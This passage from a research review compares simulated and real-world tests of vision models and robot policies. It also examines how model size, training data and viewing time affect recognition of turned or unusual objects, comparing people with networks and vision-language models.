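To fix this, they trained the detectors further on photographs mixed with some renders. This raised average precision on renders by 74.1 percent for FCOS3D and 45.5 percent for PETR, the third detector, but slightly lowered the detectors' precision on real images. The simulated test would apply to a car only if the manufacturer installed the retrained detector in it.

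The comparison covers the easiest views, which lie between recorded images. If a simulated car swerves, its camera leaves the recorded path, and no photograph exists to check the render. Lindström and colleagues found that LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to a neural network, was a good indicator of the gap, but it also needs a matching photograph. Night scenes and heavy rain are among the conditions where a simulator would be most useful, but the study left them out because no neural renderer for driving could then handle lens flare or spray.

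### The same policy on a real and a simulated robot

Repeating a simulated test in the real world is easier with a robot arm than with a car, because a researcher can put the same can on the same table many times. For SIMPLER, Li and colleagues built simulated copies of two robots' set-ups and ran policies trained on real data in both the real and simulated set-ups, for about 1,500 attempts in all.

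The researchers had to correct the simulated arm's movements as well as its appearance. They replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the joints until the simulated arm followed the real one's path. Before this adjustment, the arm missed the can. To match the real scene's appearance, they pasted a photograph of the real room behind the rendered objects, copied textures from photographs and recoloured the arm. An alternative was to randomise the background, light, table and surrounding objects and average the results.

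Correcting only some of the visual differences between simulation and reality could make the simulator's ranking of policies less accurate. In the drawer tasks, simulated and real success rates differed by 27.2 points on average with no visual correction, and by 13.6 with all corrections. With the photographic background and the corrected drawer but the original arm, the difference was 25.3 points, and the ranking was less accurate than with no correction. Li and colleagues suspect that policies react to mismatches between parts of the image.

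The table gives success rates for picking up a can. RT-1 appears at three stages of its training. The last column comes from Isaac Sim, another simulator, with randomised visual appearance.

| Policy | Real robot | SIMPLER, matched look | Isaac Sim, randomised look |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% of training | 92.0% | 71.0% | 44.1% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% | not tested |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% | 41.0% |
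| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% | 38.0% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% | 1.5% |
| RT-1, start of training | 13.3% | 2.7% | 4.4% |

Success rates in Isaac Sim have a correlation of 0.973 with the real ones, although the three best policies succeeded only about half as often in simulation as on the real robot. A high correlation means that the points lie close to a straight line, and the simulated and real rates can still differ. Someone who required a success rate of 80 percent would have rejected all five policies based on Isaac Sim, including two that meet the requirement on the real robot.

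When choosing between policies, their order matters more than their success rates. Li and colleagues propose a measure of ranking errors, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, they find the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it and take the largest difference in real success rate, then average these values over all policies. With the matched look, the simulator ranked the fully trained RT-1 first, although it came third on the real robot, 6.7 points behind the best. The largest violations are 6.7, 6.7 and 5.4 points for the top three policies and zero for the others, averaging 3.1 points. With 75 real attempts per policy, 6.7 points is five attempts, so the real order of the top three is uncertain.

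A high correlation also depends on which policies researchers include, because a barely trained policy is easy to tell from a good one. Among the four policies that succeeded at least 76 percent of the time on the real robot, the correlation for the matched look is only about 0.62. That figure is rough because it rests on four points, but it matters because developers usually have to choose between policies of similar quality. In the robot tests of *YUBI-Real2Sim*, the simulator likewise ranked the policies mostly correctly, but its success rates were far off.

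### Do simulated and real robots fail under the same changes?

Li and colleagues also changed five factors in the simulator and compared the effects with the results of Xie and colleagues, who made the same kind of changes with real robots in their study of factor pairs. The table gives the average size of the change in success rate, in percentage points, for two versions of RT-1, one trained with augmentation and one without.

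| Factor changed | Simulated, no augmentation | Real, no augmentation | Simulated, augmentation | Real, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4.8 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Light | 5.7 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Distractors | 8.0 | 11.1 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Table texture | 14.4 | 38.9 | 18.9 | 16.7 |
| Camera pose | 47.3 | 45.8 | 39.4 | 37.5 |

In simulation, as on the real robot, camera changes did the most damage to both versions. The other rows are less reliable because the simulated figures give the size of each change but not whether success rose or fell. In simulation, new backgrounds made no average difference to how often the version without augmentation picked up the can, and they raised its success in a second task from 46.7 to 55.0 percent. On the real robot, a new background lowered its success slightly. When gains are allowed to offset losses, new table textures lowered this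 version's success by about 10 points in simulation, compared with 39 on the real robot.

One test checked a prediction made in simulation. In the simulator, Octo-Base's success rate at picking up the can ranged from 0 to 29.3 percent depending on the colour of the robot's arm, while RT-1-X's ranged only from 50.7 to 65.3 percent. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper. Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29.3 percent to zero, and RT-1-X's from 76.0 to 52.0 percent. This matched the simulation in relative terms, since Octo-Base lost all of its successes and RT-1-X about a third, but the losses in percentage points were similar.

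*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) varies 14 factors across 20 simulated tasks, which range from opening a drawer in under 100 steps to emptying a dishwasher in more than 1,000. The factors include the colour, texture and size of the objects, the table, the light, distractors, the camera, friction and mass. Changing one factor lowered the tested models' success by 30 to 50 percent, and changing all of them together lowered it by at least 75 percent. Models that build a 3D picture of the scene from depth cameras still performed well when the cameras were moved, because they do not work directly from the captured view. Changes of colour and distractors still reduced their performance.

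For the real-world check, Pumacay and colleagues 3D-printed the objects for four tasks and varied each factor in two ways. They report an average R² of 0.614 between simulated and real success (a correlation of about 0.78). R² was 0.74 to 0.94 for seven factors, including the colours of the table and the light, and about 0.5 for camera pose, table texture and the colour of the object to be moved.

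This is weaker evidence than Li and colleagues' paired runs, because the simulated and real scores belong to different models. The researchers trained one copy of a policy called PerAct on simulated demonstrations and another on five real demonstrations per task. They also calculated R² for each factor from success rates on the four tasks. If inserting a peg is hard and sliding a block is easy in both simulation and reality, R² will be high even for a factor that has no effect. Comparing how much each factor lowered success in simulation and in reality would remove the influence of task difficulty. Similar success rates also don't guarantee a high R². Under new table textures, the two copies' success rates differed by less than 5 percent, yet R² was only moderate.

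### Changes that break vision-language-action models

*LIBERO-Plus* tested ten vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements. It changed one factor at a time in simulated tasks that most of the models had nearly mastered. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the models. OpenVLA-OFT appears with and without the robot's wrist camera.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Arm's starting position | Light | Background | Layout |
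|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 72.3 |
| π₀ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| π₀-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 34.3 |

Moving the camera or changing the arm's starting position lowered success the most. OpenVLA-OFT did much better with a wrist camera, but the test moves only the camera that watches the scene from outside, so the wrist view stays familiar. The higher score therefore does not mean that the model copes better with an unfamiliar view. When the researchers blacked out the outside camera, three models still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 percent of attempts. With both cameras blacked out, success was close to zero.

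For five of the models, adding unfamiliar objects to the table lowered the success rate only slightly, but moving the target object lowered it sharply. These models had apparently learned where the target usually stands. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, its success rate fell almost to zero, and it tended to fetch the original object.

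The researchers also changed two factors at once for OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 attempts per condition, and found that success was consistently lower than expected if the factors' effects were independent. This conflicts with Xie and colleagues' finding that the effects of most pairs do not compound, though the two studies used different models, tasks and sizes of change.

Much of the camera problem comes from views missing in the training data. After further training on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, a version of OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 92.8 percent of the tasks with a moved camera, up from 55.6 percent. On tasks with a changed starting position, success rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent.

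Newer models have largely overcome that second weakness. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a robot model trained on the benchmark's official demonstrations and reports that it succeeded in 98.2 percent of tasks without any changes and 96.2 percent with changed starting positions. Its success rate over the whole benchmark was 87.8 percent, 2.1 points higher than that of π₀.₅, a successor to π₀. According to the paper, the method does not by itself solve the problems caused by moved cameras or large rearrangements of objects.

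Comparing models on the same tasks also helps separate real gains from chance. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) tested a new training method on 1,506 of the tasks with two underlying models, Ovis-U1 and Wan. With Ovis-U1, 71 moved-camera tasks succeeded only with the new method and 9 only with the baseline. With Wan, the counts were 31 and 28. Each policy tried each task once, so chance could easily produce the difference for Wan, but not the one for Ovis-U1.

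## Larger models, web-scale training data and human comparison

Larger models trained on more images usually score higher on photographs, but whether they also handle turned or half-hidden objects better depends on the measure. Suppose a small model recognises 60 percent of upright mugs and 20 percent of overturned ones, while a large model recognises 80 and 35 percent. The large model is 15 points better on overturned mugs. It has a wider robustness gap, losing 45 points instead of 40 when the mugs are overturned, but it keeps a larger share of its upright accuracy, 44 percent instead of 33.

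Scores from different studies are hard to compare because the studies rarely share objects, poses or scoring rules. The useful evidence comes from studies that tested several models on the same renders.

### More training images

*PUG* tested two CLIP models with the same network, ViT-B/32, which divides an image into patches 32 pixels wide. One was trained on 400 million captioned web images from LAION and the other on 2 billion. *PUG* also tested ViT-L/14, a larger network with smaller patches, trained on 400 million images. The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet photographs and on PUG: ImageNet.

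| Test images | ViT-B/32, 400 million | ViT-B/32, 2 billion | ViT-L/14, 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 62.9 | 66.6 | 72.8 |
| Object turned (yaw) | 41.6 | 43.8 | 51.8 |
| Object tipped forwards or backwards (pitch) | 23.8 | 24.8 | 29.0 |
| Object tipped sideways (roll) | 20.9 | 21.8 | 26.4 |
| Size | 40.1 | 42.2 | 50.6 |
| Texture | 34.4 | 34.7 | 41.1 |
| Background | 24.4 | 26.0 | 33.0 |
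| Light | 5.7 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

Training on five times as many images raised accuracy by one to two points when pose, size or background varied, but lowered it by 2.4 points when lighting varied. Accuracy on ordinary photographs rose by 3.7 points. Accuracy on pitched objects was 37.8 percent of accuracy on photographs for the model trained on the smaller dataset, and 37.2 percent for the model trained on the larger one. With varied backgrounds, the ratios were 38.8 and 39.0 percent. Most scores therefore rose roughly in proportion, with little sign that unusual scenes benefited more than ordinary photographs. Without a canonical accuracy, it is unclear from these scores whether the robustness gaps changed.

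Ibrahim and colleagues report a canonical accuracy. They tested two CLIP models without training them on renders. OpenAI's original was trained on 400 million images and the other on 2 billion LAION images.

| Factor changed | Accuracy, 400 million | Accuracy, 2 billion | Gap, 400 million | Gap, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (canonical) | 30.1% | 31.9% | | |
| Pose | 16.0% | 15.9% | 14.1 | 16.0 |
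| Size | 18.4% | 18.2% | 11.7 | 13.7 |
| Background | 23.6% | 26.8% | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Light colour | 28.3% | 31.9% | 1.8 | 0.0 |

The model with more data was slightly better on canonical images and no better on turned or resized ones, so its pose and size gaps were wider. Its background and light gaps were narrower. The light result is the opposite of the one in *PUG*, where the scores were so close to zero that little can be concluded from them. This comparison is also less controlled than *PUG*'s, because OpenAI and LAION collected their images differently.

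Ibrahim and colleagues also compared four kinds of network pretrained on either ImageNet-1k (1.2 million photographs) or ImageNet-21k (14 million). The next table shows results averaged over the four kinds after fine-tuning on upright renders.

| Factor changed | Gap, 1k | Gap, 21k | Accuracy, 1k | Accuracy, 21k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 50.4 | 47.7 | 32.3% | 37.6% |
| Background | 21.0 | 16.8 | 61.6% | 68.4% |
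| Size | 21.2 | 17.9 | 61.5% | 67.3% |

They conclude that models trained on the larger set are substantially more robust. The averages do point that way, but training on about twelve times as many photographs narrowed the 50-point pose gap by less than three points. The average gap widened in two of the eight comparisons, counting linear evaluation and fine-tuning separately. For the fine-tuned ResNet-50, the background gap grew from 18.4 to 29.9 points with the larger set.

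Some of this unevenness is probably unrelated to the amount of data. The two ResNet-50s came from different research groups, and the ImageNet-1k version used an improved training recipe. Both versions of iBOT, which learns from unlabelled images, came from the method's developers. With more data, iBOT's average gap widened slightly in linear evaluation, from 23.6 to 24.6 points, but narrowed after fine-tuning, from 22.3 to 17.1 points.

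The content of the training images mattered more than their number. When Ibrahim and colleagues varied the pose of 95 percent of the objects used for fine-tuning, the four ImageNet-1k networks recognised about 68 percent of turned objects, up from 32 percent, and the ImageNet-21k networks recognised about 74 percent, up from 38 percent. Fine-tuning on turned objects added about 35 points, and the larger pretraining set added about 6. However, the gain from fine-tuning would probably be smaller on photographs, because the turned training objects were renders of the same kind as the test images.

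Ruiz and colleagues found a larger effect of pretraining in their rendered kitchens. They tested the Base versions of ConvNext and Swin with and without pretraining on ImageNet-22k, another name for roughly the same collection of 14 million photographs. Pretraining raised top-five accuracy in the kitchens by 8.7 points for ConvNext and 11.4 points for Swin, but accuracy on ImageNet photographs by only about 2 points. Testing only on a standard photo benchmark can therefore miss much of the benefit of extra data.

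More training data may not help if it is the wrong kind. In *PUG*'s left-or-right test, fine-tuning CLIP on about 250,000 captioned renders barely helped, and fine-tuning on a million did no better, leaving its score at 50.2 percent.

### Larger networks and what changes with them

In *PUG*'s comparison of CLIP models, replacing ViT-B/32 with ViT-L/14 helped far more than quintupling the data. Accuracy rose by 8.6 points across backgrounds, 10.2 points for yaw and a little over 5 points for pitch and roll. But the patches also shrank from 32 to 14 pixels across, so the larger model splits the same image into about five times as many patches. Part of the gain may come from finer detail, which a smaller network with 14-pixel patches could also use.

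The two ResNets in *PUG* allow a cleaner comparison, since ResNet-101 is essentially a ResNet-50 with more layers. ResNet-101 scored 0.8 points higher on photographs but 7.1 points higher for yaw, 3.1 for pitch, 2.7 for roll and 3.3 across backgrounds. Depth seems to help with unusual scenes even when it hardly affects accuracy on photographs.

Comparisons across families of models are much harder to interpret. BiT, trained on 300 million photographs, scored 20.5 percent across *PUG*'s backgrounds, the lowest of the eleven models. ResNet-50, trained on about 1.2 million, scored 29.5 percent. The two models also differ in size, training method and date, so we can't conclude from these scores that more data makes a model depend on the background.

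Ruiz and colleagues controlled for more of this by testing ConvNext and Swin in several sizes. The Base versions have roughly three times as many parameters as the Tiny versions (89 million versus 28 million), but their top-five accuracy on the renders was only 3.5 points higher for ConvNext and 4.1 for Swin. Among the networks pretrained on ImageNet-22k, doubling the size from Base to Large added 8.7 points for ConvNext and 4.8 for Swin. This could mean that larger networks make better use of a larger training set, but two pairs of networks are weak evidence.

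The ranking of model sizes also depends on the scoring rule. With top-one scoring, ConvNext's accuracy was 24.7 percent for Tiny, 27.7 for Small and 23.5 for Base, but Base did best of the three with top-five scoring. Every scene contains a dining table, which may explain part of this difference.

Ruiz and colleagues report that larger networks and larger training sets also improved the conserved share, the proportion of correct answers that stay correct after a change, for every factor they studied, including occlusion. This is more convincing than the raw accuracy, because the conserved share tends to be higher for networks that recognise only the easiest objects before the change. That should lower the large networks' scores, yet on average they kept more of their correct answers.

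A network's design and training recipe can matter as much as its size. ResNet-50 and three other older convolutional networks lose half their accuracy when about 10 percent of an image's patches are missing, and nearly all of it when about 40 percent are missing. Ruiz and colleagues repeated this test with ConvNext, whose smallest version is only slightly larger than ResNet-50. The ConvNext networks kept much of their accuracy with half the patches missing.

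Abbas and Deny found the same mixture of causes when they compared a wide range of networks on rotated objects. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, a later paper co-written by Deny, summarises the pattern. Networks trained on more images generally did better. Training on rotated copies of photographs helped with rotations within the image plane, such as a picture hung sideways, but much less with rotations in depth. Networks did worst when the object was 90 degrees from its usual position, whichever way it had turned.

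The most robust network in that comparison, a version of EfficientNet, still failed on 14.5 percent of random poses. It was trained on ImageNet and 300 million automatically labelled photographs, its training images included rotated copies, and it takes images 475 pixels wide. The network had all these advantages at once, so its lead cannot be credited to any one of them.

### Views that change a model's features

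Another way to compare models is to examine how steady their features are as the camera moves. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, did this for nine foundation models, large pretrained networks that other programs build on. For a view v, they calculated

instability(v) = average distance between the features of v and those of neighbouring views

A view is unstable if shifting the viewpoint by a few degrees changes the model's features a lot. The data consisted of renders of 8,200 household objects, with 72 views of each at 5-degree steps, and videos of about 19,000 real objects.

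The unstable views fell into two groups. In accidental views, the camera lines up with the object so that its shape can't be seen, as when a painting seen edge-on looks like a line. The other views, such as a cushion seen from an odd angle, are unusual but not ambiguous. For the rendered objects, the table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on each model's features.

| Model | Stable views | Unusual views | Accidental views |
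|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.6% | 74.0% | 63.2% |
| SigLIP | 96.0% | 81.8% | 73.8% |
| DINO | 92.4% | 78.4% | 69.4% |
| DINOv2 | 95.3% | 76.4% | 72.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.1% | 88.4% | 79.3% |

DINO and DINOv2 are nearly the same size, at 86 and 89 million parameters, but DINO was trained on ImageNet and DINOv2 on 142 million images. DINOv2 was more accurate on stable views, but its gap for unusual views was wider, at 18.9 points compared with 14.0. On the real videos, DINOv2's gap for unusual views was 14.9 points compared with DINO's 13.3, and its gap for accidental views was 5 points narrower. Here too, more data raised accuracy without reliably making models less sensitive to viewpoint. DINOv2 also uses an improved training method, so data may not explain all of the difference.

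Comparisons down the columns are risky, however, because each model has its own set of unstable views. Michalkiewicz and colleagues set the threshold so that 3 percent of views counted as unstable for every model, which means the share of unstable views cannot show which model is steadier. The models also disagreed about which views were unusual. The overlap between two models' sets, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common, averaged 0.12. This is well above the less than 0.02 expected by chance for sets this small, but the columns still describe largely different images. For accidental views, where geometry matters more than training data, the average overlap was 0.52.

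When CLIP chose among class names without further training, its accuracy dropped less on real videos than on renders. It labelled 78.6 percent of stable views, 68.5 percent of unusual views and 48.4 percent of accidental views correctly in the real videos. For the renders, its top five guesses included the right name for 68.7, 42.6 and 3.0 percent, respectively. The real videos may be easier because they show the surroundings, such as a kitchen counter that helps to identify a toaster seen from an awkward angle. The object categories also differ.

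These problems can carry over to vision-language models built on such features. LLaVA-1.5, a chat model that uses CLIP to process images, described an edge-on dresser as a book and a mattress as a computer. Its captions matched the reference captions more often for stable views than for accidental ones. But LLaVA-1.5 also generated the reference captions, after the researchers gave it the object's label, so the score measures how much the label changed its description, not whether the description was right.

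A person might also call the edge-on dresser a book. One annotator sorted 2,000 views into accidental and non-accidental ones and agreed with the models' grouping in 78.3 percent of cases on average, but nobody measured how often people could name the objects. Without that figure, we can't know how much of the lost accuracy a better model could recover.

### People and models on turned objects

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* uses one 3D model for each of 51 ImageNet classes, rendered without a background, both upright and in 180 random rotations. EfficientNet labelled every render. For each object, the test set includes the upright image, one rotated view that EfficientNet recognised and, if there was one, a rotated view that it mislabelled. EfficientNet recognised six objects in all 180 rotations, so the set has 51 upright images, 51 rotated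 ones that it got right and 45 that it got wrong.

Twenty-four people chose between two labels for each image, the correct one and a wrong one taken from EfficientNet's predictions. Half of them first saw each image for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150, followed by half a second of flickering noise to interrupt further visual processing. Everyone later saw the same images again with no time limit. No one saw the same object in more than one pose.

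| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| SWAG, the best of five pure vision networks | 100% | 70.1% |
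| Average of the five vision networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

Rotation had no measurable effect on people who could take their time, while the pure vision networks lost about 32 points. Rendering alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because the five networks scored between 91.1 and 100 percent when the objects were turned by only 10 degrees. More training data helped little. SWAG had learned from 3.6 billion Instagram photographs but scored only 3 points above the group's average, although the other networks in the group had learned from 1 million to 14 million images.

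With two labels to choose from, guessing gives 50 percent, so a score of 70 percent is worse than it sounds. If a viewer knows the answer for a share k of the images and guesses on the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1

Corrected for guessing, SWAG's 70.1 percent corresponds to recognizing about 40 percent of the rotated objects, and GPT-4o's 84.8 percent to about 70 percent. The correction is rough because the wrong labels were ones EfficientNet had favored, and other networks may favor them too.

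The choice of images did work against the networks. On rotated images that EfficientNet had recognised, the five networks averaged 80.0 percent. On those it had mislabelled, they averaged 54.2 percent, barely better than guessing. Nearly half of the rotated images were of the second kind, although EfficientNet had failed on only 14.5 percent of random poses in the earlier comparison. If the test had included failures in that proportion, the networks would have averaged about 76 percent:

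0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2 ≈ 76.3

People scored close to 100 percent on both kinds of image, so this correction narrows the gap between people and networks by about nine points but leaves most of it. When Kassaw and colleagues asked people to name half-hidden objects in real scenes, people beat the best network by only about three points. Unusual poses, at least without a background, seem to create a larger gap between people and vision networks than occlusion does.

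### Viewing time and kinds of error

When people saw an image for only 40 milliseconds, their accuracy on rotated objects fell to the level of the networks. At 150 milliseconds, they regained most of their lead. The researchers suggest that recognising an unusual pose takes extra processing, perhaps signals that loop back between brain areas or a gradual build-up of evidence. The networks pass each image through their layers once, which takes the same time for every image.

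The comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds supports this explanation, because only the viewing time differed. The comparison with unlimited time is less clean, because there the two labels were on the screen from the start, while in the timed conditions they appeared only after the image had gone. With unlimited time, people could look at an odd shape and test "stretcher" and "matchstick" against it. They had also seen every image once before, although the researchers expect that to matter little because the task was so easy.

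Viewing time also matters when interpreting claims that networks have caught up with people. An earlier study found networks close to human accuracy on many kinds of distorted image, but people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds. The study also used distortions such as blur and altered colours, which leave an object's overall shape in place.

Similar accuracy doesn't mean similar vision. To compare errors, the researchers calculated

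κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

where two viewers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Two viewers who are each right 70 percent of the time would agree on 58 percent of images by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they agreed on 79 percent, κ would be 0.5. The networks agreed with one another significantly more than they agreed with people at 40 milliseconds. All the networks took the stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it from its overall shape. People had trouble with a jellyfish that the networks identified, possibly from the pattern on its body.

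The researchers conclude that people rely more on an object's structure and networks more on its details. Their examples fit this conclusion, but they are a handful of images chosen after the results were known. The researchers point out that changing the texture of the 3D models while keeping their shape would test the idea directly.

### Vision-language models and the limits of the test

The vision-language models in the table differ so much that they are hard to describe as a group. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored within about a point of people who had no time limit, while Claude 3 Opus scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers counted any answer outside the two labels as wrong, which may help explain how a model can do worse than chance.

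Gemini's result has several possible explanations. Like people, a vision-language model receives the two labels with the picture and may be able to check each label against the picture, whereas a pure vision network only compares two of its 1,000 output scores. Gemini's training data may have contained more images or more rotated objects. The 3D models were also freely available online, so Gemini may have learned from pictures of the same objects. Google has published too little about Gemini's training data to decide between these explanations.

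On the images that EfficientNet had mislabelled, rewording the question also lowered Gemini's score from 95 to 91 percent and raised GPT-4o's from 76 to 78 percent. Swapping the order of the two labels had no effect. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore depend on the prompt.

A model that does well on rotated objects may still fail on other images. GPT-4o chose the right label for 84.8 percent of the rotated objects, but its performance fell by almost half on images from AdvDreamer, the program that searches for bad viewpoints of objects in photographs. The AdvDreamer images were deliberately searched for, and the model had to describe them and answer questions instead of choosing between two labels. Both differences make the task harder and closer to how people use such a model. The rotated objects also had no background, so the scores don't measure how the model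 handles misleading scenery or objects partly hidden by others.

These assistants date from 2023 or 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. The code and data are public, so repeating the test on newer versions would be simple, but Gemini's scores leave almost no room for improvement. A harder version could ask for the object's name without offering labels, place the object in familiar and unfamiliar rooms, and hide part of it. It would also need new 3D models that no one had posted online, and people would have to answer the same questions for comparison.
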